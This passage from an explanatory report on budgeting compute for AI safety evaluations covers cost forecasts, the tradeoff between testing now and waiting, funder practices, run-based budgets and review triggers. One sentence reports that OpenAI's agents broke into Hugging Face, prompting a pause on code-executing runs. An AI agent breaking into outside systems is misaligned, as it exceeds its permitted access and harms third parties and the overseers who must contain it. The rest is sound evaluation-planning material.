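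Few funders would let one part of a programme's budget grow ninefold in two years. If the programme has only $400,000 a year for subject models and the cost of each run triples every year, it can afford one-ninth as many runs after two years. A team on a fixed grant can therefore use a forecast of rising costs to estimate how much testing it will have to give up.

Even if models were free, the programme would still spend $400,000 on staff, so its budget can't fall by more than a factor of 2.5. If pay rises by 5% a year, staff will cost an extra $41,000 after two years, more than ten times the entire bill for models in the first forecast. METR's head, elizabethbarnes, describes pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing", so 5% may be too low.

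The floor would drop if models took over some of the staff's work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If the programme could hand over a quarter of its staff work at little cost, the floor would be $300,000. But a team that finds hiring difficult may well use the freed time to run more tests. Staff costs would then stay the same, and spending on models would rise.

### Testing now or waiting

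Cottier (2025), in the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues against waiting for a capability to become cheap before testing it. Testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year. The same capabilities later become cheap for everyone, including people who would misuse them, so an evaluator who waits for the price to fall saves money but learns about a danger only when it is already widespread.

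The length of the warning depends on how fast the cost falls. If a capability costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches a lower price *p* when *C / rᵗ = p*, so the time this takes is

*t = ln(C / p) / ln(r)*

The table applies this to a capability that costs $50,000 to use today and becomes affordable for almost anyone at $500.

| What the price follows | Annual decline factor | Years from $50,000 to $500 |
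|---|---|---|
| Cheapest adequate model (Epoch AI's average) | 13 | 1.8 |
| Cheapest adequate model, top of the 5 to 10 range | 10 | 2.0 |
| Cheapest adequate model, bottom of that range | 5 | 2.9 |
| Quality-adjusted average of models on sale (Zhu) | 1.7 | 9 |
| One model's own list price (Zhu) | 1.07 | 66 |

The first three rows apply to the spread of a dangerous capability, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the cheapest one that works. The warning time could be shorter than 1.8 years. If the cost of a newly reached capability falls 66% a quarter at first, and the decline then slows as Roodman and Bye measured, the cost falls a hundredfold in about 1.4 years.

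The rate in the last row applies to an evaluator who needs results about a particular model, so waiting saves almost nothing. Waiting saves money only when the evaluator wants to study a capability in general and can do so later in a cheaper model, which may be more brittle than the original.

Where waiting does save money, most of the saving comes early. Suppose the test itself also costs $50,000 today, a little more than the total Hugging Face reports for HAL's agent runs, and *r* is 10.

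| Delay | Cost of the test | Saving | Warning left before the price reaches $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $0 | 24 months |
| 6 months | $15,800 | $34,200 | 18 months |
| 1 year | $5,000 | $45,000 | 12 months |
| 2 years | $500 | $49,500 | None |

The second year of delay saves only $4,500 and uses up all the remaining warning time, so it is hard to justify for any capability that might be dangerous. Whether to wait the first six months is less clear, and an evaluator can decide based on how long a defence takes to prepare. If hospitals need 18 months to secure their systems against a new kind of attack, the test has to be finished within six months. If they need two years, the test has to happen now, and may still be too late if the cost falls faster than expected.

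Cottier's argument has limits. He says it is unclear whether costs will keep falling so quickly. A low price also doesn't give everyone access if the only capable models refuse dangerous requests. A government or criminal group that can spend $50,000 doesn't have to wait for prices to fall, so there is no warning period against such groups, which strengthens the case for testing early. AISI similarly said in 2026 that as tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford the large token budgets that reveal a model's strongest abilities.

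An evaluator with little money can start with a few expensive runs on a new model to see whether it has a dangerous ability, since one success is enough to establish that. Measuring exactly how often the model succeeds takes many more runs, and some of those can wait for a cheaper model with the same ability.

### How funders and institutes pay for computing

Public figures on computing budgets are scarce, but they suggest that organisations set these budgets in very different ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. IFP consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at similar institutes.

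IFP's estimate starts with staff costs. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8. At that rate, the $400,000 for staff in the example programme would pay for little more than one person. IFP then adds 10% to salaries for other overheads. It budgets 8% of the resulting sum for computing and another 10% for contracts and grants. Computing therefore makes up about 7% of the total, or $5.7 million of the $84 million.

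Computing is such a small share of the total that cheaper computing would save CAISI very little, but a rise in its cost could matter a great deal. If the computing bill tripled each year, it would reach $51 million after two years and raise the total to about $130 million. IFP's 8% also ties computing to the number of staff, although the cost of testing depends more on how many models come out and how long their runs are. The 8% comes to about $31,000 a year per employee, less than the estimated $37,000 for one pass of GPT-6 Astra through the 68 Erdős conjectures.

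IFP expects evaluations to last for many years without major updates, which would let CAISI do most of the engineering early and then move staff to other work. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, since the strongest models already succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite.

Some funders pay for computing separately. Epoch AI lists a $600,000 grant for its "compute budget" from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, followed by $22.7 million in general support in October. It doesn't state how long either grant has to last, so the amounts don't show what share of its costs goes to computing. A separate grant makes it harder to move money between computing and salaries. It can also run out quickly. The attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost over $220,000, equal to more than a third of Epoch AI's computing grant.

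Governments can also allocate chips instead of money. AISI's *About* page lists priority access to public computing separately from its annual funding, so that funding may not cover some of AISI's computing. The AI Research Resource, one of the British programmes involved, also serves start-ups. In three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in total, according to Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, the price of an H100 in mid-October, those hours would cost over $180 million.

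An allocation in GPU-hours protects a team from rising chip rents, and the team keeps the benefit when software becomes more efficient. But it only helps with models the team can run itself. An evaluator can't use public chips to run Claude or GPT-6 Astra unless the developer hands over the model, so a team that tests closed models still needs money or an agreement with the lab.

Labs sometimes promise a share of their computing power to safety work. OpenAI promised 20% to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

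A percentage needs a clear base as well as someone to enforce it. If a lab promises 20% of the chips it has today and its capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the promise covers only 3% of its capacity after two years. OpenAI's estimate has a clearer base, since it says monitoring adds about 20% to the computing being monitored. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and customers wouldn't pay for it. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, so it may find it harder to avoid charging them.

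### Budgeting in runs

Setting a budget in runs instead of dollars keeps the amount of testing fixed when prices change. A funder could agree to pay for five runs on each of 100 tasks for each of eight new models, or 4,000 runs in total, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. AISI reported in March 2026 that runs with this limit on its hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, the plan would cost about $40,000. If the average price doubled, the funder would pay $80,000 for the same work.

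Such an agreement moves the risk of a price rise from the team to the funder, who will probably want a ceiling. If the ceiling is $60,000 and the average run costs $20, the team can afford 3,000 runs. The agreement should state in advance whether the team will drop models, tasks or repeats if the planned runs would exceed the ceiling, because each cut harms the results in a different way. Dropping repeats makes the results noisier, but dropping the longest tasks could cause the team to miss the abilities that are most important to find.

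Setting the token limit requires a separate rule. AISI and Irregular suggest plotting the cost per success at several limits. With a very low limit, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the limit rises, then goes up again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will never succeed.

Suppose 100 attempts cost $400 in total at one limit and produce 20 successes, and cost $750 at a higher limit and produce 30. Each success costs $20 at the lower limit instead of $25, but the lower limit produces a third fewer. A team that needs to know the most a model can do should spend beyond the point where each success is cheapest. According to METR, new models also tend to improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly reach at any price.

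AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops helping a model solve harder tasks. Until then, a team can write a stopping rule into its plan. For example, the team could keep doubling the computing limit until a doubling adds less than two points to the score, up to a maximum the funder has approved.

Stopping some tests early can free money for longer runs elsewhere. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. A 57% saving cuts the workload by a factor of 2.3, which offsets slightly more than one yearly doubling, but a team can make that saving only once.

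Those tests used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, and the saving is smaller when a team has planned fewer runs. It may also be smaller in safety tests, where a single rare success can be what evaluators most need to find. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Evaluators can first run the full test while the tool records what it would have saved, which gives them a measured figure to put in the budget.

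### Reserves and agreements with labs

Today's bill is a sensible upper limit for the cost of supporting models, as long as the workload stays the same. Subject-model costs have no such limit, so the largest reserve should go to them.

In the example programme, a cautious plan for the first year might allow $400,000 for staff, $800,000 for subject models (a doubling), and $134,000 for supporting models, which is the upper end of the earlier 80% forecast interval for long-established work. The total is $1.33 million. A further $400,000 in reserve would cover subject-model costs if they tripled rather than doubled. The funder could hold this reserve and release it only when a new model's scores are still rising at the planned token limit.

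Free or discounted access can replace much of that money. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which no outside evaluator could have bought. But METR's head has listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, since an evaluator that depends on a lab's tokens has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. An agreement is safer if it sets the number of runs, names the models and their successors, lasts longer than one release, and leaves the evaluator free to publish.

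The agreement should also cover interruptions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited path for running code fairly quickly and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to new, more secure systems. Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August, however. A team that can't run its tests still has to pay its staff, so it needs other useful work ready, such as writing tasks or analysing old transcripts.

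Free tokens also need the same protection as money. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, they used $600,000 of credit that a model developer had given METR for free, as much as Epoch AI's compute grant, and nobody noticed for weeks. A daily spending cap on each key limits such a loss. With a cap of $5,000, a theft that goes unnoticed for three weeks costs at most $105,000, or at most $5,000 if someone acts on an alert the same day.

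### When to revise the budget

A yearly review is too slow for the parts of the budget that depend on models. The US President's request for the 2027 financial year included $27 million for CAISI, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger hacking abilities. IFP suggests that the government could cover such funding gaps from a Commerce Department fund for one-time costs, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI changed its plans even faster, widening its monitoring of Astra in August and again in September.

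A quarterly review can catch most changes, with an extra one whenever a lab releases a major model. These signs should lead a team to revise its figures:

| Sign | Change to the budget |
|---|---|
| The cheapest adequate grader has cost the same for two quarters | Lower *r* for supporting models towards 1.5, the rate for better chips alone |
| Scores are still rising when runs reach the token limit | Raise *g* for subject models and ask for the reserve |
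| An old grader or monitor misses known problems in a new model's transcripts | Budget for that job at the newest models' prices |
| A provider sets a retirement date or ends a promotional price | Use the price of the cheapest tested replacement, or the full list price |
| A lab cuts free tokens or pauses access | Price the planned runs at list price, or postpone them and keep the staff budget |

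The review has to track each part of the budget separately, because different cost changes can produce similar totals. After one year, the example programme costs $1.64 million if subject-model costs triple and supporting-model costs fall fivefold, and $1.60 million if prices stay flat and the model workload doubles. Those totals are too close to tell the two cases apart, although a year later the programme costs $4.0 million in the first case and $2.8 million in the second. The first-year bill for supporting models does distinguish them, at $40,000 in the first case and $400,000 in the second.
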